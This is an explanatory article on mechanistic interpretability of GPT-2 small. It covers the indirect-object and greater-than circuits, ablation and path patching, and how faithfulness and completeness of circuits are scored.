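# Completely explaining one capability of a small language model

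## What is to be explained, and how parts of a model are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Programmers write the procedure that trains a language model, but training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. People can't tell how the model works just by looking at them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what is known about how they do it.

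One way to address the gap is to pick a single narrow task and explain, part by part, how one model performs it. Since about 2022, researchers have done this for several tasks, often in the model GPT-2 small. They have explained a good deal, but every such explanation of a naturally trained language model (one trained on ordinary text, with no attempt to keep its internals simple) has left a remainder, meaning behavior it does not reproduce or account for.

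Researchers have several reasons to seek a complete explanation of one capability of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far weaker than current chatbots. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hope it will eventually expose safety problems in powerful models. They started with the simplest models because large ones were too complex to begin with. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, compare it to the study of model organisms in biology, where findings about a fruit fly often hold for other species. Researchers can also test an explanation of a small model nearly exhaustively, and if even these explanations miss some of the model's behavior, partial ones for much larger models deserve less trust. Not everyone in the field shares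 the aim of complete understanding. Barez and colleagues call it ambitious interpretability and list it as one of six current research orientations.

### From a sentence to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It predicts the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has fourteen tokens, and an English reader would continue it with "Mary".

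The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another by adding to it and reading from it.

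The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Researchers say the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. It then averages the tokens' vectors using these weights, passes the average through a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what information it moves depend on separate matrices, so researchers can study them separately. At the final "to", for instance, a head might attend to "Mary" and add a vector that makes "Mary" a likelier next word. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector there through a set of neurons (simple units with a nonlinear response)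 and adding the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final "to" into logits, one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit difference for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John".

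Every part adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original token (apart from a rescaling step at the end). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the full sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can use it to calculate how much a given head directly raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". This direct contribution can miss part of the head's effect, since a head in layer 7 may add nothing toward either name and still determine where a head in layer 9 attends. To measure the full effect, researchers have to intervene in the model while it runs.

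### What counts as one capability

Before a capability can be explained, it must be defined by a set of prompts, a rule for the right answer, and a measure of success. "GPT-2 small can tell who received the drink" is too loose because it specifies none of these. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The right answer was the name that occurs once (the indirect object) rather than the name that occurs twice, and the main measure was the average logit difference between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, that average was 3.56. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

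What has to be explained depends on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over, both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in about 23% of cases. The obvious method for the original prompts is to discard the repeated name and output the other one. That method gives no answer on the new prompts, yet the model still usually favored the right name, and whatever accounts for this was not part of the original capability.

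The rule for which answers count as right matters just as much. If any name counts as right and any other word as wrong, the parts to look for are those that signal that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that comparing "Mary" with "John" misses these parts because they raise the scores of both names.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right, with "Mary" as the expected next token. This need not conflict with the 99.3% figure, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" but a third word above both. Two other measures are common. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over next tokens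 differs from another, and is zero only when they are identical. An explanation can do well on logit difference and badly on KL divergence if it gets the two names right but the other tokens wrong.

Even for a single capability, whether the model can do the task, where in the model the computation happens, and what algorithm it uses are separate questions that are easily confused. Only the first can be answered from behavior alone. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on the two-name task, all between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. They looked for the smallest set of heads that makes the model give a different prompt's answer when those heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs from that prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five models, which shared a training recipe and differed only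 in their random starting point, needed two each.

Knowing which parts of a model produce a behavior also doesn't determine what algorithm they use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so tiny that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subsets of its neurons reproduced the behavior perfectly, and a single subset could often be interpreted as logic gates in several incompatible ways. Conversely, different connections need not mean different algorithms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automated method to find the connections that five models use to copy a repeated sequence, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The method found different connections for rare and common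 tokens, but these worked about equally well on either kind, and the tests gave no reliable evidence of different computations.

The usual answer to "where" is a circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections claimed to carry out a capability. The parts may be whole heads, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, or single neurons. A circuit becomes an explanation once someone also says what its parts compute. This last step is the difficult one, because one can always give an exact account without it by writing down every multiplication the model performs on the prompt. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such a trace amounts to a formal proof that the model gives this output for this input, but is a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A complete explanation must therefore be much shorter than the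 trace without losing anything that matters.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a part of the model matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a value that lacks information from the current prompt, and checking how this affects the answer. For example, if a late head copies "Mary" to the final "to", they can ablate that head to see whether the answer depends on it.

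Zero ablation sets the head's output to zeros, which is simple but arbitrary. Later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a roughly constant input, so removing it can make the answer worse for reasons unrelated to Mary.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of other prompts. This keeps what those prompts have in common and removes what varies among them, so the choice of prompts affects what is tested. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, for example one in which Alice and Bob went to the store and Carol gave the drink. This keeps information about the grammar and the positions of the names, but removes information about which names appear and whether one is repeated. If they had averaged over the original prompts, which always repeat a name, the average would still have indicated that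 a name was repeated, and the model could have used that information.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".

Activation patching means copying internal values from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt and saves the internal values. The corrupted run uses the altered prompt, here the one in which Mary gives the drink. The patched run uses the altered prompt again, but with one part's value restored from the clean run. In an invented example, the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. Restoring that part has closed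 2.1 of a gap of 7, or 30%.

Copying in this direction tests whether a part is sufficient to bring the right answer back. Copying from the altered prompt into the original, which is resample ablation, tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. The two tests often disagree. If two heads both copy "Mary" and either is enough, ablating one changes little, so both look unnecessary, even though restoring either one brings the answer back. If one head works only with the help of another, restoring one alone achieves nothing, while ablating either does damage. This problem arises in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over copying the name only after researchers knock out the heads that normally do it.

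The parts a test finds also depend partly on the altered prompt and the method. Swapping the giver from John to Mary exposes parts that depend on who gives and who receives, but it misses parts that respond only to the presence of two names, because those behave the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit, so that everything the circuit is supposed to respond to varies. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name with adding random noise to its vector, and found different sets of heads to be important with the two methods. When they patched one head at a time and scored the result by logit difference, they also missed two of the three main heads that copy the name.

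### The recovered fraction

The arithmetic that graded one head above can grade a whole explanation. Keep the parts that the explanation names, ablate everything else, and measure how well the model still does:

recovered fraction = (explanation score − baseline score) / (model score − baseline score)

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this formula with logit difference as the score and the model with all its parts mean-ablated as the baseline. They call the result faithfulness, the usual word for how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the intact model. For example, if the intact model scored 4.0, the circuit alone 3.3 and the fully ablated model 0.5, the recovered fraction would be 2.8 divided by 3.5, or 0.8.

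The fraction can exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small push toward the wrong name, so a circuit that leaves them out may favor "Mary" more strongly than the intact model does. If the circuit above scored 4.7, the fraction would be 1.2. That is no better than 0.8, because the explanation is supposed to match the model, and both fractions are 0.2 away from 1.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) report a severe case in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divided the logit difference of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by that of the full model, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. The ratio was 0.895 on the original kind of prompt, 1.285 with one extra mention of Mary, and 2.586 with two. The model had got worse on the harder prompts while the circuit had not. They traced the discrepancy to the test itself. Ablating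 everything outside the circuit cut the paths through which the extra mentions of Mary would have confused the heads that detect repetition. This steered the isolated circuit toward the right answer, whereas the intact model gets no such help. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an even higher figure, 3.48, for a circuit that handles one type of sentence whose opening is easy to misread.

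The baseline matters as much as the circuit. The formula can be rewritten as 1 minus the ratio of the explanation's shortfall to the gap between model and baseline, so a lower-scoring baseline makes the same explanation look better. In the invented example, the shortfall is 0.7 whatever the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the fraction is 0.8. If the baseline is a run on the prompt with the giver swapped, which might score −4.0, the same circuit gets 0.91.

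The same holds for loss, where both differences in the formula are negative and the signs cancel. *Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Yao and Prakash (2024), gives a version whose baseline is a model that assigns every token the same probability. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that baseline has a loss of about 10.8. If the model's loss is 3.0 and the explanation's is 4.0, the recovered fraction is 0.87. Against a baseline that uses only how common each word is, with a loss of perhaps 7.0, the fraction falls to 0.75. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that, for the two-name task, a circuit's score also depends on the kind of ablation, even when the baseline is fixed. A recovered fraction therefore means little unless one knows what was ablated, how, and which baseline was used.

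## The circuits for indirect objects and for greater-than

Until 2022, most mechanistic explanations covered either a simple behavior in a small model or a complicated behavior only in general terms. Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted a detailed account, from input to output, of something GPT-2 small had learned from ordinary text. They chose the two-name task because it occurs naturally in language and a short procedure solves it. A year later, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) applied the same method to a simple arithmetic task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Variengien worked on both projects.

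### The heads that pick out Mary

For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the procedure is:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry this out. The table lists the seven classes of these heads, roughly in the order in which they act. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

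| Class | Heads | Position where they act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
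| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | varies |

Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "and", so the vector at "and" also encodes which word came just before it.

At the second "John", two classes of heads detect the repetition in different ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word. Here that word is "and", which the previous-token heads have marked as following "John". Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads as a way of continuing repeated text. After "John and" has appeared once, they make "and" more likely after the next "John". In this circuit, they and the duplicate-token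 heads instead add a signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, along with information about where it first occurred.

S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) bring that signal to the final "to". Name movers at that position attend to earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The signal steers them away from both occurrences of "John", which leaves "Mary". The earlier heads pass along only which name to avoid, so "Mary" doesn't enter the calculation until the last step, when the name movers copy it.

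The other two classes don't correspond to any step of the procedure. Negative name movers attend to names as name movers do, but lower the names' logits, which makes the model less confident in "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that this is a form of hedging, since a confident wrong answer produces a high loss in training. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of the two negative name movers, head 10.7, as a copy-suppression head, which works against repeating earlier words, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats it as such.

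Backup name movers normally do little to favor "Mary". Wang and colleagues discovered them when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. Even head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference, now raised it slightly.

### Working back from the output

The researchers found these heads in the reverse order, starting at the logits. Ordinary activation patching wasn't precise enough for this, because it mixes a head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one part on another along a chosen route. It takes a sender (a head), a receiver (the final logits, or one input of a later head) and four runs of the model:

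1. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run an altered prompt and save those activations too. Here the altered prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the altered prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after it compute as usual, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

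Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through them. The MLP layers do recompute, so a "direct" effect here includes anything that travels through MLPs. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the final logits as the receiver, only a few heads mattered. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues found that the first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). They also tested whether the heads copy names, without running a full sentence. They took the vector for a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's fixed matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five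 tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 gave the same result with the sign reversed.

The researchers next asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". A head computes a query at its own position and a key at each earlier position, and it attends where query and key match well. It also computes a value at each position, which is the information it moves. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little about the task. The researchers therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at the final "to", and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched the routes from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

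They repeated the step with the S-inhibition heads as receivers. Patching the values at the second "John" identified two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9). Patching the keys identified three more heads, whose attention patterns were less tidy. Finally, they patched the keys of the induction heads and found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

To test whether the heads behave this way outside sentences about John and Mary, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. Head 0.10 did not show this pattern, although it does seem to attend to earlier copies of names in ordinary text.

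*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also provides independent support for the connections between the classes. It traces the answer's score backward through a single run of the model without replacing anything. Three connections were checked over 100 prompts: from S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries, from duplicate-token and induction heads to S-inhibition values, and from previous-token heads to induction keys. For each connection, the expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of third or better. The two methods could have disagreed, because a head can contribute a lot to an answer that the model would still give without it. The comparison leaves out heads in the first layer, which get high scores on any prompt, and two of the three duplicate-token heads are in that layer.

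### What the signal contains

The second step of the procedure is to drop the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads could do this by passing on either which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from specially built sentences. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, John is still the repeated name, but his first mention is in a different position from the original sentence. Outputs from such sentences carry the right name and the wrong position.

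With the original outputs, the logit difference was 3.55. With the right name but the wrong position it was −0.99, so the model now favored "John". With the right position but random names it was 2.45. With both reversed it was −3.16. The researchers summarized all six combinations in a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, while "name" is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. Position counts more than twice as much as the name, so the heads work more by steering attention away from where "John" first appeared than by suppressing the name itself. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

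They did not work out how the model represents that position. Adding words at the beginning of the text left the logit difference almost unchanged, which was some evidence against a count from the start, and they expected the model to use the distance between the two mentions of John. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that the signal is instead whether John came before or after the "and" in "John and Mary". The evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. In layer 5, three features had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all three became active on a repeated name that had earlier stood next to the word "and".

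Two experiments tested this. Each took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name from an altered prompt. The first prompt had different names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. The second prompt only replaced "and" with "alongside", which preserved 43%. These results rule out distance as the main cue. The 43% may be preserved because distance is a minor cue or because "alongside" partly works like "and".

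### The 87% and what it leaves unexplained

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads at the positions where they act and mean-ablated every other head. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 away from the intact model's 3.56, a gap of 13%. People usually quote the remaining 87%. In the terms used earlier, this is a recovered fraction with a baseline of zero, meaning no preference between the names.

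The paper's numbers don't entirely agree. A table in its appendix implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the complete circuit, which would be 74% of the model's. Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit again and got a ratio of 0.895, which supports the higher figure. Wang and colleagues also checked that every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, they found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's. The circuit did worse on a test of component completeness.

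The largest omission is the MLP layers. The researchers left all twelve intact, so the 87% comes from 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. They focused on attention heads because only heads can move information from one word to another, which is most of this task. This justifies starting with the heads, but it doesn't show that the MLPs are unimportant. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but ablating all of these layers together took the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit. Something in those layers is necessary, and the researchers didn't identify it.

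Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the output of induction heads comes to act as a pointer. They guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but did not test this. Their account covers only the choice between the two names, not cases where the model gives a third word a higher probability than either name.

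The circuit's boundary also depends partly on the researchers' choices. They counted eight heads as backups because each had an effect above 2% after the name movers were ablated, a cutoff they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

This matters because researchers now use the circuit as the correct answer when they test automatic methods for finding circuits. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, judged their method partly by how well it recovered the heads in this circuit and in the one for greater-than. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, did the same and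 called the two circuits "ground-truth". A method tested this way can score lower for leaving out a head that only just cleared an arbitrary cutoff.

### How the model picks a later year

Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. They varied the start year and chose the noun from a list of 120 that can have a duration, such as "dynasty", "siege" and "romance". The model splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so it produces the last two digits in a single step. The researchers left out years such as 1700, which form one token and would never be split in normal text.

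Their main measure counts all the possible years:

probability difference = total probability of years after 32 − total probability of years up to and including 32

The score runs from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. Its top choice was always a valid year. Its probabilities rose sharply just after the start year, then fell off after another 15 or 20 years. The researchers suggest that the falloff reflects how long such events usually last in the training text. They also measured the sharpness of the rise by subtracting the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. The average difference was 6.0%.

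For path patching, the researchers changed the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A part that normally favors years after 32 will then favor years after 01, including many that are too early. Working back from the logits, they found a circuit of seven heads and four MLP layers.

The heads are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. At the end of the sentence they attend to the "32" in 1732 and copy it forward. When the researchers converted the heads' outputs into scores over the vocabulary, the start year got the highest score. On their own, the heads would therefore favor "32", which is a wrong answer. Their role is to supply the later layers with the year to compare against. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the circuit for indirect objects. Such overlap is probably common, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse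 Autoencoders* estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks.

The comparison takes place in MLPs 8 to 11. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 mainly raises the first 50 or so of those years, which limits the predicted length of the war. MLP 8 works mostly through the layers above it, and its own output doesn't favor later years. Patching its direct route to the logits cut performance by 14%, while patching its routes through the other MLPs cut it by 39%. For MLP 10, the cuts were 56% for the direct route and 16% for the indirect routes.

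To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues let the real start year reach the output only through the circuit's connections and fed the 01 version to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the model's (dividing the rounded figures gives 89.0%). In the reverse test, where the circuit received the 01 version and the rest of the model received the real one, the difference was −36.6%. Using that result as the baseline instead of zero raises the recovered fraction to 92%. However, the circuit's cutoff at the start year was sharper than the model's, at 8% compared with 6%.

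This score is not directly comparable with the 87% for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact, whereas here the late MLPs are part of the circuit and the test disrupts the inputs they receive from outside it. The first version of the greater-than circuit does not explain what happens before the seven heads. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced the start year back to the input by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer, which lowered the score only slightly, to 71.5%.

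### Where the greater-than circuit carries over, and where it misfires

A circuit found with one sentence template might explain the model's behavior only on that template. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested the original circuit on other prompts that call for a larger number, ablating everything outside it each time. The circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on prompts about prices, such as "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17".

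A third kind of prompt was a rising list, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17". The circuit recovered only 67.8% on this prompt. Path patching showed that the model was using the whole original circuit along with MLP 7 and two more heads, 7.11 and 6.1. Adding those three parts raised the figure to 90.3%.

The circuit activates on some prompts where it leads to wrong answers. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 small favors later ones. It makes the same mistake with "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", where the second number should be smaller because BC years count down. The circuit explains these mistakes as well as it explains the right answers, even though the explanation was built from prompts the model gets right. On its own, the circuit reproduced more than 90% of the behavior, and disrupting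 its parts improved the model's answers. These results support the explanation.

The model also fails on some prompts where it relies on heads and MLPs outside the circuit. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it predicts "32", although favoring later years would have been correct. Given a list of years in decreasing order, it splits its predictions about evenly between years before and after the last one. Hanna and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small neither memorizes each answer nor has a general ability to compare numbers. Instead, something in the prompt triggers a mechanism for favoring larger numbers, but does so unreliably.

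### How close each account comes to an algorithm

One could write the procedure for indirect objects as a few lines of code and use it to predict what the model will do with a new sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the name "Mary" as well as "John", and the model got worse, as the procedure predicts. As a control, they added another mention of John instead, which does not affect the procedure. The model was also unaffected, and preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time.

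But the procedure gives no answer when both names repeat. Nainani and colleagues tested the model on such prompts and found that it still favored the right name about 89% of the time. They then searched for the circuit behind that behavior and found all the original heads again, with some extra connections from the added words. The list of parts therefore holds for more sentences than the algorithm does. The heads compute something that matches "drop the repeated name" on the original prompts but differs from it elsewhere. The results on position and "and" suggest that the model steers attention away from a place in the sentence rather than counting names.

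The account of greater-than includes no comparable procedure. It explains how the start year gets to the late MLPs and shows that later years come out of them, but it doesn't explain how the MLPs compare the years. The researchers set out to explain that comparison, and they write that they "cannot provide a conclusive answer". The MLPs might have some general way of comparing numbers, or they might contain what amounts to a table of the acceptable end years for each start year, and either would produce the same circuit.

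Hanna and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for the start years lie in numerical order, which would be a natural basis for comparing them. But removing the directions that carry this order barely changed the model's performance. A stronger method, which removed all the information about the start year that a linear readout could extract from the heads' outputs, only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

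They also examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10. No neuron can make the comparison alone, because each one adds a fixed pattern of scores over the years, and the input changes only the strength of that pattern. Adding up the patterns of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of greater-than, and using 100 or 200 gives a sharper one. This shows that the answer is a sum of many small contributions, but it doesn't show what rule, if any, those contributions follow.

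*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) comes closer to describing the model's method as a rule. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP layer, giving the same output while using only a few active features at a time. When a transcoder replaced MLP 10, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, while it took many more of the layer's own neurons to match that. The features are also easier to describe. Each becomes active for start years in a certain range and raises the scores of the years that follow. A reader could apply this method by hand, finding the range that contains 32 and then favoring the years after it.

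The transcoder account of greater-than is still an approximation, and it covers only one of the three MLP layers that make the comparison. The transcoder did not recover the model's full performance. When features were added in order of how much they varied across prompts, the 24th made the result sharply worse because it raised all the years about equally. The account of indirect objects explains even less about the MLPs, since all twelve were left intact from the start.

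## What a circuit reproduces and what it leaves out

The 87% for indirect objects and the 89.5% for greater-than are both faithfulness scores. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still lack parts that the model uses. Component completeness, which means that the circuit includes all of those parts and their backups, therefore needs a separate test.

### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

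Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model that has two identical paths from input to output. Either path is enough to produce the right answer, so together they work like a logical OR. Suppose the model scores 4 if at least one path works and 0 if neither does (the numbers are invented). A researcher who finds only one path and ablates everything else still gets a score of 4, so the circuit is perfectly faithful even though it contains only half of the mechanism.

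The omission shows up when the researcher removes path A from both the circuit and the model. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has path B and scores 4. Wang and colleagues turned this into a general test. For any set K of parts in the circuit:

incompleteness = | score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K |

A complete circuit has a low incompleteness score for every possible K. When K is empty, the score is the ordinary gap between circuit and model, so faithfulness is only one of the many tests a complete circuit must pass.

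Standard search methods tend to miss parallel paths. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which several parts can feed into a later one. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them. Most search methods ablate one connection at a time and keep those whose loss changes the output. This finds every input to an AND gate or an ADDER, but may discard inputs to an OR gate. Researchers also want circuits to be small, and the smallest fully faithful circuit keeps only one input to each OR gate.

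Searches that restore connections one at a time find every input to an OR gate but can miss inputs to AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore also run a search that removes connections, and compare the results. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they classed a connection as part of an OR gate if only the restoring search found it. Removing one such connection barely changed the output, as expected for an OR gate. These gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

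### The completeness test on the indirect-object circuit

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, far too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, whole classes such as all the name movers, and sets that they built up one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

Random sets and whole classes of heads gave low scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the targeted search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. With those heads removed, the circuit and the model behaved differently. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually couldn't interpret them. The search may not have found the worst set, so the true maximum could be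 higher.

The faithfulness score did not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues also built a 13-head circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the half-size circuit was slightly more faithful. But it failed the easier completeness tests. When the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and this circuit, the model did much better. In the targeted search, both circuits did about equally badly, so including the other 13 heads had fixed the omissions that simple tests can find, but not the worst ones.

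Completeness is hard to establish partly because of self-repair, a model's tendency to make up for a lost part. A head's importance can depend on which other heads are still working, as with the backup name movers. To find every backup, researchers would have to ablate heads in combination, including heads outside the circuit, and there are more than 67 million combinations.

It is also unclear whether a complete circuit should include the backups. They do little on a normal prompt, so an account of how the model picks "Mary" could reasonably leave them out. But they are needed to predict what happens when part of the model is damaged. The completeness test requires them because it compares the circuit and the model after both are damaged.

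Chen and colleagues use a test that takes less compute. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the model can still do the task. In the toy model, this reveals the missing path, because the model still scores 4 without path A. But if a missing part works only together with a part of the circuit, removing the circuit disables both, and the test doesn't reveal the omission.

### One circuit, several scores

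The faithfulness score measures how well a circuit works alone, but it also depends on choices unrelated to the circuit, such as the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the 26 heads again with all the MLP layers intact. The recovered fraction was 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. Edge Pruning, an automated method that learns which connections to keep, produced a circuit that scored 1.486 with mean ablation. The ideal score is 1, so this was much worse than the 26 heads. With resample ablation, the same method scored 1.002, and the 26 heads did much worse.

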